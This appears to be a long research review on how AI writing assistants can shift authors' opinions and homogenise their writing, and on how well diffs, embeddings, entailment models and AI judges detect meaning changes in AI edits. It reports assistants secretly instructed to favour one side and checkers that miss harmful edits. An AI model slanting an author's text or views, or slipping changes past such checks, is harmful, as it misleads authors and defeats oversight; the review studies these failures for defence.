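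Even a rejected suggestion sometimes determined what the writer wrote about. Two participants disagreed with the suggestions they saw and felt a need to argue against them.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the logs from the 2023 social media experiment. These logs add detail about what happened in that experiment, but they are not separate evidence that AI changes opinions. Of the 1,291 usable sessions, 462 came from people who had written alone.

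People who wrote with an AI assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner than people who wrote alone. Suggestions were on their screens for roughly 110 seconds per session. If the people writing alone had seen suggestions whenever they naturally paused, the total would have been 72 seconds. Much of the time saved on typing seems to have been spent reading and judging the suggestions.

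The researchers sorted the text into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and global connections. A topic's share of the suggestions predicted its share of the finished posts very well (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.85). A topic with 10 percentage points more of the suggestions than another typically had 6.4 points more of the finished posts. In the words people typed themselves, the difference was 2.4 points, and the link was weaker (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.51). These are averages over whole groups, so they predict an individual's post less well.

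Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic also multiplied the odds that a writer would mention it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when counting only text the writer wrote without accepting suggestions. For example, if a hypothetical topic would otherwise appear in 20 percent of posts, it would appear in about 50 percent, or about 29 percent when counting only self-written text.

Some of this link probably exists because the writer's text influences the suggestions. The assistant continues what the writer has begun, so a person who starts a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Comparing the two assistants gives better evidence of their influence on the writer, because the researchers assigned them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends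 and family.

These experiments don't establish why a person's opinion would move along with the topics. Williams-Ceci gives three possible explanations from older psychology, and Jakesch and colleagues discuss a simpler one, that writers learn something new. The last column of the table contains inferences about editing, which none of the experiments tested.

| Explanation | Why the writer's view would move | What it would imply for edits to a finished draft |
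|---|---|---|
| New arguments | The suggestions contain points the writer had not considered. | Polishing would have little effect, but added reasons could persuade. |
| Cognitive dissonance | Writing something one doesn't believe is uncomfortable, so the belief changes to fit. | The effect would be strongest after the author has sent or signed the edited text. |
| Self-perception | People work out what they think partly from what they have written. | Authors without firm views would be most affected, especially if they forget which words were the AI's. |
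| Biased scanning | Arguments for one side come to mind more easily after the writer has worked with them. | One edit would do little, but rereading a slanted draft over many rounds could do more. |

New arguments can't easily explain the whole effect. In the social media experiment, the assistant's side was stronger from the first sentence onwards, whereas gradual persuasion would have shown up more towards the end.

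Biased scanning seems to best explain why the warnings failed. On the self-perception account, a warning should help, because someone who learns that a biased tool shaped their essay has a good reason not to treat the essay as a guide to their own opinion. A warning should also ease the discomfort of having written something they don't believe. But it doesn't make the arguments harder to recall. Biased scanning would also explain why people's opinions shifted even when they accepted none of the suggested text, since they still had to read and consider the suggestions. This is weak evidence, because the experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

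### Assistants with no instruction to take a side

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) studied an assistant closer to an ordinary product than one secretly instructed to argue for fracking. The researchers asked GPT-4o only for short, relevant completions and did not tell it to favour any culture. Of the 118 participants, 60 in India and 58 in the United States, 65 received suggestions. Each participant wrote about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

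The first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Three Indian participants who had suggestions chose sushi, while none who wrote without them did. Most participants who had suggestions ignored the first one and wrote about what they liked, though sometimes in a more generic way. An essay on Diwali written without AI describes worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. One written with AI describes lights, sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which is also accurate but could describe Christmas with few changes.

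The average similarity between Indian and American essays, measured by sentence embeddings, rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. Comparing AI-assisted essays from one country with unassisted essays from the other shows that Indian writing moved towards American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing moved towards Indian writing by 0.12. A program trained to guess the writer's country from the leave-request email was right for 83 percent of emails written without AI and 60 percent of those written with it. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

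The embedding result is less certain than its very small p-value suggests, because the test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as separate observations even though they all come from the same 118 people and each essay appears in dozens of pairs. The experiment also measured writing, not belief. A person who writes "rich flavors and spices" in place of a recipe from Malabar hasn't necessarily changed their mind about biryani. Agarwal and colleagues do show that a model can shift text in a consistent direction without being told to. The neutral essays by heavy AI users in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also don't show whether the writers' opinions changed, because the researchers classified only the essays.

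The best evidence on whether ordinary models change opinions comes from conversation, and it is mixed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model. When told to argue for one side, the model moved attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to ordinary conversations. Without that instruction, the researchers found no persuasive effect, and the data rule out even the smallest effect they had said in advance would matter.

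*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found that people moved in a pro-feminist direction after talking to GPT-4o, even when the model had no assigned position. The 616 participants in the UK first said whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked to the model aloud for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The model was also more persuasive when its assigned position was pro-feminist than when it was the opposite, which suggests that it already leaned that way.

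These results may be compatible. Aldahoul and colleagues report an average, which could hide an effect on a single issue where a model has a strong leaning, and speech may work differently from text. Still, the null result is a good reason not to assume that an ordinary AI editor changes its users' politics. However, an author reading an edited draft sees the model's opinions under their own name, whereas a person in a conversation can tell which opinions are the model's.

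### Does the change last?

None of these co-writing experiments checked weeks or months later whether people still held their new opinions. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants was probably temporary. Studies of deliberate persuasion by chatbots give a rough idea of how long such effects last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer, and an effect of 12.9 percentage points fell to 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months.

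If the effect of co-writing faded at the same rate, a shift of half a point would shrink to about a fifth of a point after a month and less than a tenth after ten months. Regular use could renew the shift each time, or people could get used to the assistant and start to resist its influence. There is little evidence yet for either possibility.

Even an effect that lasts only an hour, though, may be enough to interfere with preserving an author's intent. Authors usually approve an edit within minutes of reading it, when any shift in their view is probably largest. If they later return to their original view, they may find that they have sent a letter they no longer agree with.

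### Autocomplete and editing

Edits to a finished draft probably affect the writer's beliefs less than autocomplete does. Autocomplete interrupts people while they are still working out what to say, whereas someone with a finished draft has already worked out some of it and has it in writing. Accepting an edited paragraph also takes less thought than building an argument around a suggestion, and people tend to be persuaded more by reasons they develop themselves. Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him.

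But edits could also have a stronger effect, because they rarely contradict the author outright, which makes a slant harder to notice, and because an author who goes through six rounds rereads the altered claim six times. Whether this changes authors' opinions is an open question, but it would be fairly easy to test by recording people's views before and after an AI edits their drafts.

### What approval shows when the author's view has moved

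Suppose the resident writing about the bus lane starts at 3, the middle of a five-point scale, and will approve any letter within three-quarters of a point of their own view. An assistant produces a letter that reads as a 4. With their original opinion, the resident would reject it because it is a full point away. But if working with the assistant has moved them by half a point, as in the experiments, they are now at 3.5 and would approve it. All the numbers except the half point are invented, but the example shows how the same influence can change a text and make its author more willing to approve it.

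The resident's approval would be sincere, and it would show that the letter is close to what they now think. But it would be evidence of what they meant at the start only if their view had not changed. The same doubt applies to the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues who said the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

Asking authors to recall their earlier view is unreliable. After the writing task in the social media experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they had thought before it. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal, but their answers differed by 14 percent of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used. Some of that difference could be chance, but the more worrying explanation is that some people's memory of their old opinion had shifted along with their current one.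 The opinions that Williams-Ceci and colleagues collected weeks in advance are so useful because they don't depend on memory. For an ordinary author, the closest equivalent is a note or draft from before the AI was involved.

### Learning and unwanted influence

A writer's change of mind can be ordinary learning, even when an assistant prompts it. If an assistant tells the resident that the council's own figures show longer journeys on Sundays, and the resident checks the figures and changes the letter, they have learned something. But if the resident becomes more confident only because an edit removed "probably" in round two and they got used to the sentence without it, they have learned nothing about the bus lane that justifies the extra confidence.

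Many cases are less clear. One person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The points about fake news and harassment were fair, but the assistant had instructions to offer only criticisms, so the writer judged each point without seeing what had been left out. True statements can still mislead if someone has selected them to favour one side.

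One possible test is whether the author would still hold the new view after learning how they came to it. The debriefing in the second Williams-Ceci experiment resembles this test, and people kept their new opinions, possibly because good arguments had convinced them. But in the earlier experiment, assistants with opposite instructions moved people in opposite directions. If both groups would keep their new opinions after a debriefing, the test can't show which group, if either, had learned something.

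This is true of nearly all opinions. Someone who had read a different book or made different friends would also think differently, and few people call that manipulation. AI suggestions differ partly because of what the author knew and asked for. A person who argues with a friend knows that the friend has opinions and can allow for them, while most participants in these experiments thought the assistant was balanced. And someone who requests help with wording hasn't asked anyone to change their mind.

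If polishing adds no facts or reasons, a change in the author's opinion is hard to call learning. The main exception is when an author reads a sharper version of their sentence and realises that it is what they believed all along. But if they would have accepted an equally fluent sentence for the opposite view, they have probably not discovered a belief.

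## How can a change of meaning be detected, and what does each method miss?

The AI may have already shifted the opinion an author uses to judge an edit, so it helps to have a check that depends only on the texts. The methods in this section compare an earlier draft with a later one and estimate whether the two mean the same thing. They can pass an edit that changed the meaning (a false approval) or flag one that kept it (a false alarm).

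The methods are easiest to compare on a single example. Suppose a draft reads:

> The new bus lane may shorten most trips, except on Sundays. The council should keep it.

| Edit | Edited version | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Full paraphrase | "Sundays aside, that recently added bus lane could make a majority of journeys quicker. Councillors ought to retain it." | None worth mentioning |
| "May" to "will" | "The new bus lane will shorten most trips, except on Sundays. The council should keep it." | A possibility becomes a prediction. |
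| Dropped exception | "The new bus lane may shorten most trips. The council should keep it." | The claim now seems to cover Sundays. |
| Reversed conclusion | "The new bus lane may shorten most trips, except on Sundays. The council should scrap it." | The writer now opposes the lane. |

A good method would pass the paraphrase and flag the other three edits.

### Counting changed words

A word-level difference, or diff, is what a word processor shows as tracked changes. The software lines up the two drafts so that as many words as possible match, then marks the rest. Edit distance turns this into a number by counting the fewest words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from one draft to the other:

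normalised edit distance = (insertions + deletions + replacements) / (words in the longer draft)

Another approach ignores the order of the words and compares how often each one appears. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used to compare the vocabulary of human and AI revisions, works like this. If *P*(*w*) and *Q*(*w*) are the shares of each draft taken up by the word *w*, and *M*(*w*) is the average of the two, then

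JSD = ½ Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *P*(*w*) log<sub>2</sub>(*P*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)) + ½ Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *Q*(*w*) log<sub>2</sub>(*Q*(*w*)/*M*(*w*))

The result is 0 when both drafts use the same words equally often and 1 when they have no words in common. The scores below for the four edits ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Edit | Words changed | Normalised edit distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
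| Full paraphrase | 16 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| "May" to "will" | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Dropped exception | 3 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Reversed conclusion | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Both measures rank the edits in the wrong order, so any threshold low enough to flag the harmful edits also flags the paraphrase, which is the only edit that should pass. Divergence is also exactly 0 when an editor changes "the benefits outweigh the drawbacks" to "the drawbacks outweigh the benefits", even though this reverses the meaning.

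The diff itself is more useful than a score based on it. Each of the three harmful edits appears as one marked change, which an author can read in seconds. The diff marks every change but doesn't show which ones matter. It stops being useful when a model rewords the whole passage, because nearly every word is marked.

### Comparing embeddings

Cosine similarity is an attempt to get past the wording. It compares the sentence embeddings of the two texts, the lists of numbers described earlier, by measuring how closely they point in the same direction:

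cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |*u*| and |*v*| are the lengths of the lists as arrows in space. Identical texts score 1. A checker then approves an edit if

cos(*e*(original), *e*(edit)) ≥ *τ*

where *e* is the embedding model and *τ* is a threshold that somebody has chosen. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) analyses this rule and lists edits that it should reject although the wording barely changes. They include attaching a description to a different noun, swapping who did what to whom, and changing what "not" applies to.

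An embedding model can rate a sentence as more similar to its opposite than to a version with nearly the same meaning. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025), a widely used model gives "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that, for a long sentence about grant funding, changing "may" to "may very well" gives a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. A single similarity threshold therefore can't reject the negation and accept the milder change.

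*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. It took pairs of sentences that meant the same thing and changed the meaning of one sentence while keeping most of its words. It then checked whether each of 29 embedding models placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was. The table gives the results.

| Change to the sentence | How often it fooled the models |
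|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 31.0% |
| A negation added | 29.2% |
| Two roles swapped ("the snake bites the tiger" to "the tiger bites the snake") | 20.8% |
| A detail removed | 10.3% |
| A word replaced by a more general one | 8.7% |

The models did worse when the real paraphrases shared fewer words with the original, so they are probably less reliable when an AI editor rewords heavily. The 10.3 percent for removed details is probably a poor guide to dropped exceptions, because Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that another model confidently classed as contradicting the original, and removing a detail doesn't usually create a contradiction. None of the five changes makes a claim more or less certain.

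*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a checker of this kind in a working system of AI agents. The checker was supposed to raise an alarm if a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original, but it caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. It raised an alarm only when similarity fell below 0.60, and the lowest score among these edits was 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

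Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much. Frias compared the harmful edits with faithful rewrites using AUROC, which here is the probability that a random faithful rewrite scores as more similar to its original than a random harmful edit does. Guessing gives 0.5. On texts written separately for the test, AUROC was 0.47 for deleted constraints, 0.44 for negations, 0.13 for changes such as "must" to "should", and 0.07 for changed quantities. The last two are much worse than guessing because these edits change one word, while a faithful rewrite changes many.

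That also means some tests make embeddings look worse than they are. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared about the same proportion of words with the original, the two strongest models distinguished them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. The embeddings do capture the difference in meaning, but in ordinary use the amount of rewording obscures it. Frias dropped two of the audit's own headline claims after finding that the same problem had produced them. The audit is small, with one annotator and ten pairs of texts for each combination of meaning and wording, so its exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

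Better training can fix some of these failures. Truong and colleagues trained their model to place a sentence far from its negation, and the similarity between "real" and "hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. But they also trained it to place a sentence close to a hedged version of itself, so "I will go to school" should be near "I will probably go to school". This suits many uses, but an author who wants to know whether an edit has removed "probably" needs a model that places those two sentences far apart.

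### Whether each text follows from the other

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. If two texts entail each other, they make the same claims, which is close to what an author wants to know. Software can estimate this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which reads two texts and gives the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The check approves an edit only if

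*p*(original entails edit) ≥ *τ* and *p*(edit entails original) ≥ *τ*

A perfect model would handle all four edits correctly.

| Edit | Does the edit follow from the original? | Does the original follow from the edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Full paraphrase | Yes | Yes |
| "May" to "will" | No | Yes |
| Dropped exception | Only if "most trips" leaves out Sundays | No |
| Reversed conclusion | No | No |

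The direction in which the check fails also shows what kind of change occurred. If the edit doesn't follow from the original, the author has something new to defend, while an edit that doesn't imply the original has lost something the author wrote. Checking only one direction would miss one of these problems.

Real models fall well short of this. An NLI model in Frias's audit had an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set of texts but 0.53 on a second, separately written set, which is barely better than guessing. The second set had only 40 edits, so the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71, and a stronger model might do better. Still, someone who tested this check only on their own examples would have trusted it too much.

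In *Sentence Smith*, two people checked 200 pairs that an NLI model had confidently labelled as contradictions, and agreed in nearly every case that the meaning had changed. A confident contradiction from such a model may therefore be worth taking seriously, though this check doesn't show how many changes the model misses. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) keeps a paraphrase only if it passes two-way entailment and an AI judge also rates it as equivalent.

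Entailment also works better for claims than for requests. "Please ask cyclists before you make the lane permanent" is neither true nor false, so it's unclear what it entails. And two texts can entail each other but differ in emphasis or voice.

### What tests of factual consistency add

Researchers have built many related tools to check whether a summary agrees with its source. They usually work in one direction, asking whether the source supports each sentence of the summary. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six of these measures on summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. For each summary sentence *s*, they used embeddings to find the *K* most similar passages *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d<sub>K</sub>* in the source, applied the measure *m* to each, and kept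 the best result:

score(*s*) = max<sub>*k*</sub> *m*(*s*, *d<sub>k</sub>*)

The summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores. This design is poorly suited to editing. If an editor deletes a whole sentence, that sentence is not scored. If the editor deletes only "except on Sundays", the shorter claim can still look well supported by the original sentence.

Mujahid and colleagues tested whether the scores stay the same when a summary's wording changes but its facts don't. They had GPT-4o rewrite the summaries in seven ways that should keep them factually consistent with the source, such as paraphrasing, simplifying and substituting synonyms. Every measure's scores changed to some extent. AlignScore and SummaC-ZS were the least reliable, and UniEval repeatedly gave lower scores to sentences that made the same point with a negation, such as "the lane is not closed" for "the lane is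 open". MiniCheck was among the most stable, although it also had trouble with negations, especially in legal text.

Stability alone isn't a reason to choose a measure, because a measure that gave every text the same score would be perfectly stable. The experiment mainly tests for false alarms, not false approvals. Two of the seven rewrites shortened the summary or added an unrelated sentence from the source, which keeps a summary factual but would count as a change in an author's own text. The researchers didn't have people check that every rewrite had preserved the facts.

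The scores also depended on how much source text the metric was given at once, which has nothing to do with the edit. AlignScore's average for the same legal summaries was 0.36 when it was given one source sentence at a time and 0.64 when it was also given two sentences on either side. Anyone who changes this setting has to choose the threshold again.

### Asking questions and listing commitments

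A checker can also generate questions from a text, answer them using each draft, and compare the answers. Mujahid and colleagues describe two tools, QAGS and QuestEval, that check summaries with questions in this way, though they didn't test either. A simple score is the share of answers that match:

agreement = (questions with matching answers) / (all questions)

For the bus lane passage, "What should the council do with the lane?" would catch the reversed conclusion, since the two versions give different answers, "keep it" and "scrap it". "On which day is there an exception?" would catch the dropped exception, but a checker would probably think to ask this only if it took its questions from the original rather than the edited draft. "What would the lane shorten?" has the same answer whether the lane "may" or "will" do so, so the checker would have to ask about certainty to catch that difference.

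Listing commitments makes this choice explicit. A person or a model lists what each draft commits its author to, sorts the items into categories, and matches them one by one between drafts.

| Commitment | Original passage | Edit that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The lane shortens trips | None |
| Certainty | Possible | "May" to "will" |
| Quantity | Most trips | None |
| Exception | Sundays | Dropped exception |
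| Recommendation | Keep the lane | Reversed conclusion |

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gives a useful starting list of meaning changes. It told human checkers to reject a paraphrase that flipped a negation, changed a number or degree of certainty, reversed a comparison, swapped subject and object, left out a name, or made any other addition, omission or weakening that altered the claim.

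A list of the matched commitments is more useful than an average. Each harmful edit leaves four of the five commitments intact, so a lost hedge and a reversed recommendation both score 80 percent, although they are not equally serious. In an essay with 100 commitments, an edit that reversed the conclusion would still score 99 percent.

Extraction can also go wrong before the comparison begins. If the model writes down "the lane shortens trips" for both drafts, the check will miss the change from "may" to "will", however carefully it matches the claims. A more formal format doesn't necessarily help. *Sentence Smith* turns sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, but the paper notes that these graphs leave out some information about tense and about how much of the sentence words such as "all" and "not" apply to. Matching can also miss claims that have no counterpart in the other draft.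 The certainty figures for academic abstracts in *From 'May' to 'Is'* covered only claims that the judge could match, so a deleted claim wouldn't have counted.

### Scoring programs for one kind of document

Extraction is much more reliable when the documents have a predictable structure. Laban and colleagues relied on such structure when they wrote the scoring programs for DELEGATE-52, each of which uses a parser to sort one type of document into its parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe. They also checked whether general measures would have given similar results.

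The researchers took 9,851 documents that models had tried to restore to their original form and scored each with edit distance, word overlap, embeddings and two AI judges. Some were easy to score because half the text was missing, so they also looked at a harder set of about 4,600 restored documents whose length was within 20 percent of the original's.

The best general measure was GPT-5.4 used as a judge. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.634 with the purpose-built scores on the full set and 0.474 on the harder one. Simple word and character measures, which cost nothing to run, reached about 0.40 on the harder set. BERTScore, which matches the embeddings of individual words, scored only 0.284, probably because it processes only the first 512 tokens, about a page of text.

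Laban and colleagues conclude that general measures capture at most 25 percent of the variation in the purpose-built scores. That is true of the harder set, where the figure is about 22 percent (0.474<sup>2</sup>), but on the full set it is about 40 percent (0.634<sup>2</sup>). The harder set matters more to an author, because edits that ruin a text by cutting half of it are easy to notice.

Word and character measures scored documents too low because of harmless differences in wording, while embeddings and AI judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious mistakes. Averaging the measures might cancel out some of these scoring errors, but there's no reason to expect the two kinds to be the same size.

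This comparison assumes the purpose-built scores are correct. They are probably better than the alternatives, since the researchers tested them by removing parts of documents and checking that the scores fell in proportion. But when a judge and a parser disagree, the parser could occasionally be wrong.

The larger problem for the bus lane letter is that no parser exists. Someone could write one for planning objections that all use the same form, with boxes for the proposal, the exceptions and the recommendation. An ordinary letter has no such boxes, and if a person has to sort its sentences into those categories, the method is the same as making a list of commitments.

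### Evidence from grammar correction

Grammar correction is a useful test case because it is supposed to leave the meaning alone. The traditional way to score a correction is to compare it with a human expert's. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, used several such measures, including PT-ERRANT, which they chose to assess whether the student's meaning survived. GPT-4o scored 0.55 on PT-ERRANT without extra training and 0.71 after training on expert corrections of learners' essays.

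Some of that improvement may reflect the model learning to make the same choices as the experts. Labib and colleagues looked at 1,730 cases in which the trained model's correction differed from the expert's. Two AI judges assessed each case, and people decided the ones where the judges disagreed. They rated the model's correction as good as the expert's or better in 73.76 percent of cases. A different correction is therefore weak evidence of a worse one, and even weaker evidence of a changed meaning. The expert can also be wrong about what the student meant, having had to guess from the same faulty sentence.

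Other measures don't need an expert's version. According to *gec-metrics* (2025), a software library for this kind of evaluation, SOME uses models trained on human ratings of grammar, fluency and preserved meaning, while Scribendi combines a language model's score for how natural a sentence is with a measure of how much its text has changed. Their results can conflict badly with comparisons to expert edits. On one set of essays, Scribendi ranked untrained GPT-4o first among the five individual models that Labib and colleagues tested, while the standard comparison with expert edits ranked it last.

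In *JELV*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged each correction separately. They prepared 2,797 sentence pairs that each differed by one edit, and experts decided whether the edit was grammatical, kept the meaning and improved fluency. Three AI models then judged the edits in turn, with the second and third each reviewing the previous model's explanation and verdict. Accuracy rose from 84 percent after the first model to 91 percent after the third. A much smaller and cheaper model, trained on these verdicts, reached 79 percent.

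An edit had to pass all three criteria, so 91 percent isn't the rate at which the judges detected changes of meaning. Judging one edit while the rest of the sentence stays fixed is also easier than the task most authors face, because an AI that rewords a whole paragraph presents its changes all at once.

### The Semantic Audit

In November 2026, *Same Change, Different Meaning* introduced *Semantic Audit*, a test that measures how much difference this makes to an AI judge. It starts with 80 short English passages from a public dataset of text written by language models. The researcher planted one change to a commitment in each passage. Forty changes affected how possible or necessary something was, 29 affected frequency or quantity, and 11 affected precision, such as replacing "roughly" with "exactly".

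Each altered passage then went to the judges in three conditions:

1. The judge saw the original and a version in which only the planted change was different.
2. The judge saw the original and a version in which Gemma 4 31B had reworded everything around the altered sentence, while copying that sentence exactly.
3. The judge saw the same reworded version, along with a short checklist.

The checklist required the judge to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, statement of possibility or necessity, frequency, scope and causal claim. Added or missing claims and changes in certainty were reasons to reject a passage even if its gist was the same. The researcher had chosen this checklist because it worked best in an earlier study, but the 80 passages were new.

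Each judge should have rejected the passage every time. The table shows how many times each one approved it instead. The totals differ because some responses were unusable.

| Judge | Planted change alone | Inside a reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 |
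| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with usable verdicts in both conditions, rewording raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. No judge approved a change made on its own but rejected the same change in a reworded passage. The checklist reduced false approvals by 24 to 76 points.

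Missing verdicts don't explain these results. The researcher required at least 95 percent complete pairs and good performance on control passages, and only three of the eight comparisons met all the criteria. But every effect keeps the same direction even if each missing verdict is counted in the least favourable way.

Most of the AI judges did well at detecting a change of meaning when an editor changed one word and left everything else alone, but they started missing it when there were also many harmless rewordings. Embedding checks that use cosine similarity are most misleading in the one-word case, because the two texts are nearly identical.

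### Did the judges see the change?

In one passage, the planted edit changed "often" to "always" in the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the edit when it was the only change. When the passage was also reworded, DeepSeek approved it on the grounds that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" didn't alter the overall meaning. With the checklist, DeepSeek rejected the reworded passage and cited the change in frequency.

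DeepSeek clearly detected the change but wrongly classified it as unimportant, which is a fairly natural reading of instructions to check only whether the passage preserved the meaning. The checklist probably worked partly by making that standard stricter. A better model might still make this mistake if it applied the same loose standard.

The judges' explanations give a rough idea of how common this was. Qwen mentioned both the original and the replacement word in 13 of its 27 explanations for approving a reworded passage, compared with 8 of 60 for DeepSeek, 5 of 18 for GLM, and none of 61 for Gemma. A judge may mention the words for another reason, or notice a change without mentioning it, but the counts suggest that Qwen often noticed the change and excused it. Gemma may have missed it more often, though it also approved 45 percent of the bare changes, where there was nothing else to look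 at.

### How much the audit can support

The planted sentence was the same in both versions, but in the small review mentioned earlier, most of the reworded passages had a possible second change of meaning. The higher approval rate is therefore more striking, since the judges had more reasons to reject those passages. But the checklist's effect is harder to interpret, because the judge may have rejected some passages for the extra changes and not the planted one. In at least one case, the rewording also added an exception that made "always" less absolute, so approval might not have been a mistake.

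One annotator chose the planted changes, and other people might consider some of them trivial. Gemma was the only model that wrote the reworded passages, and other rewriters might hide the changes better or worse. The source passages came from language models, so the audit doesn't show how judges would treat a person's own draft. The judges were relatively small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

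The most serious gap for an author is that the audit didn't measure how often the checklist makes a judge reject a sound paraphrase. The control passages, which should have passed, differed from the original only by an added heading. A judge with the checklist would have got a perfect score even if it rejected every reworded passage, but it would be useless to someone who wanted a paragraph reworded. GLM accepted 69 of 77 added headings with the checklist and 74 of 78 without it, which may be an early sign that the checklist makes judges reject acceptable edits.

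Evidence from another task suggests that strict judging can reject good edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two AI judges to check edits to reviews that were supposed to change one opinion, such as the reviewer's view of the food, and little else. Requiring both judges to approve was good at keeping out bad edits, but it also rejected half of the edits that had worked according to human labels, partly over fluency or other changes that the labels didn't cover.

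The same researchers also planted errors. At most 10 percent of reversed opinions got past both judges, while 52 to 88 percent of minor factual changes did. The approval rule deliberately tolerated minor changes, and some of the planted ones were trivial, so not all of these approvals were mistakes. The results still show how much detection depends on what the person writing the instructions considers minor. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) provides a fuller test, in which a judge should change its verdict when the meaning flips and keep it when only the wording or layout changes.

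A high approval rate can also mean that the editor barely changed the text. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service that rewords text without changing its meaning, therefore reports edit distance alongside an AI judge's verdicts. It found that cosine similarity mostly matched the judge's verdicts, while edit distance was almost unrelated to them and so added new information. A high cosine score is therefore little extra reassurance if an AI judge has already approved the edit. In DELEGATE-52, both AI judges and cosine similarity tended to overrate documents that only looked right.

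### Comparing many drafts

A method that works for one edit may not suit ten rounds of editing, because even a low rate of false alarms adds up. If a checker wrongly flags 5 percent of unchanged claims, it will produce about two false warnings per round on a letter with 40 such claims, or about 20 over ten rounds.

Questions and lists of commitments have the advantage that they can stay the same from draft to draft. An author who checks a list once, against the first draft or the last version they approved, can compare every later draft with it. If they change their mind about the bus lane, they update one line. They can't update a similarity score this way, so they would have to work out whether a fall from 0.94 to 0.91 came from their own change or the AI's.

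Checking for a change of meaning can be inexpensive. In DELEGATE-52, using GPT-5.4 as a judge cost roughly $4 to $5 per 1,000 documents, or about half a cent per draft, though this would have been expensive for the full experiment. The native speakers who checked paraphrases for *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, and corrected the faulty ones, earned $125 to $200 for 200 pairs of sentences, or about 60 cents to a dollar per pair.

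| Method | Cost | What it catches | What it misses | Use over many drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level diff | Almost nothing | Every changed word | Whether the change matters | Good for light edits, unreadable after heavy rewording |
| Edit distance and word-frequency divergence | Almost nothing | Large changes in wording | "May" to "will", dropped exceptions and reversals | Good for tracking how much the wording has changed, but not the meaning |
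| Cosine similarity of embeddings | Almost nothing | Changes of subject | Small edits to certainty, quantity or direction | Poor as a test of meaning |
| Two-way entailment | Low | Clear contradictions and, in principle, stronger or weaker claims | Many changes in unfamiliar text, as well as emphasis and voice | Possible, if tested first on similar writing |
| Questions answered from both drafts | Moderate | Changes that a question covers | Anything the questions leave out, often including certainty | Good if the same questions come from a fixed baseline text |
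| Lists of commitments | Moderate, plus the author's time to check the first list | Changes to certainty, exceptions and conclusions, if the list records them | Errors in extraction, as well as emphasis and voice | Good, because the author can update the list when their intent changes |
| Parser for one type of document | High to build, almost nothing to run | Changes to any content it records | Everything it doesn't record | Very good for structured documents, unavailable for most prose |
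| AI judge | About half a cent per document in DELEGATE-52 | Most reversals, and smaller changes when it has a checklist | Small changes inside reworded passages | Useful with a checklist and a fixed baseline text, but may reject sound edits |

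## What should an assistant do when a better sentence says something different?

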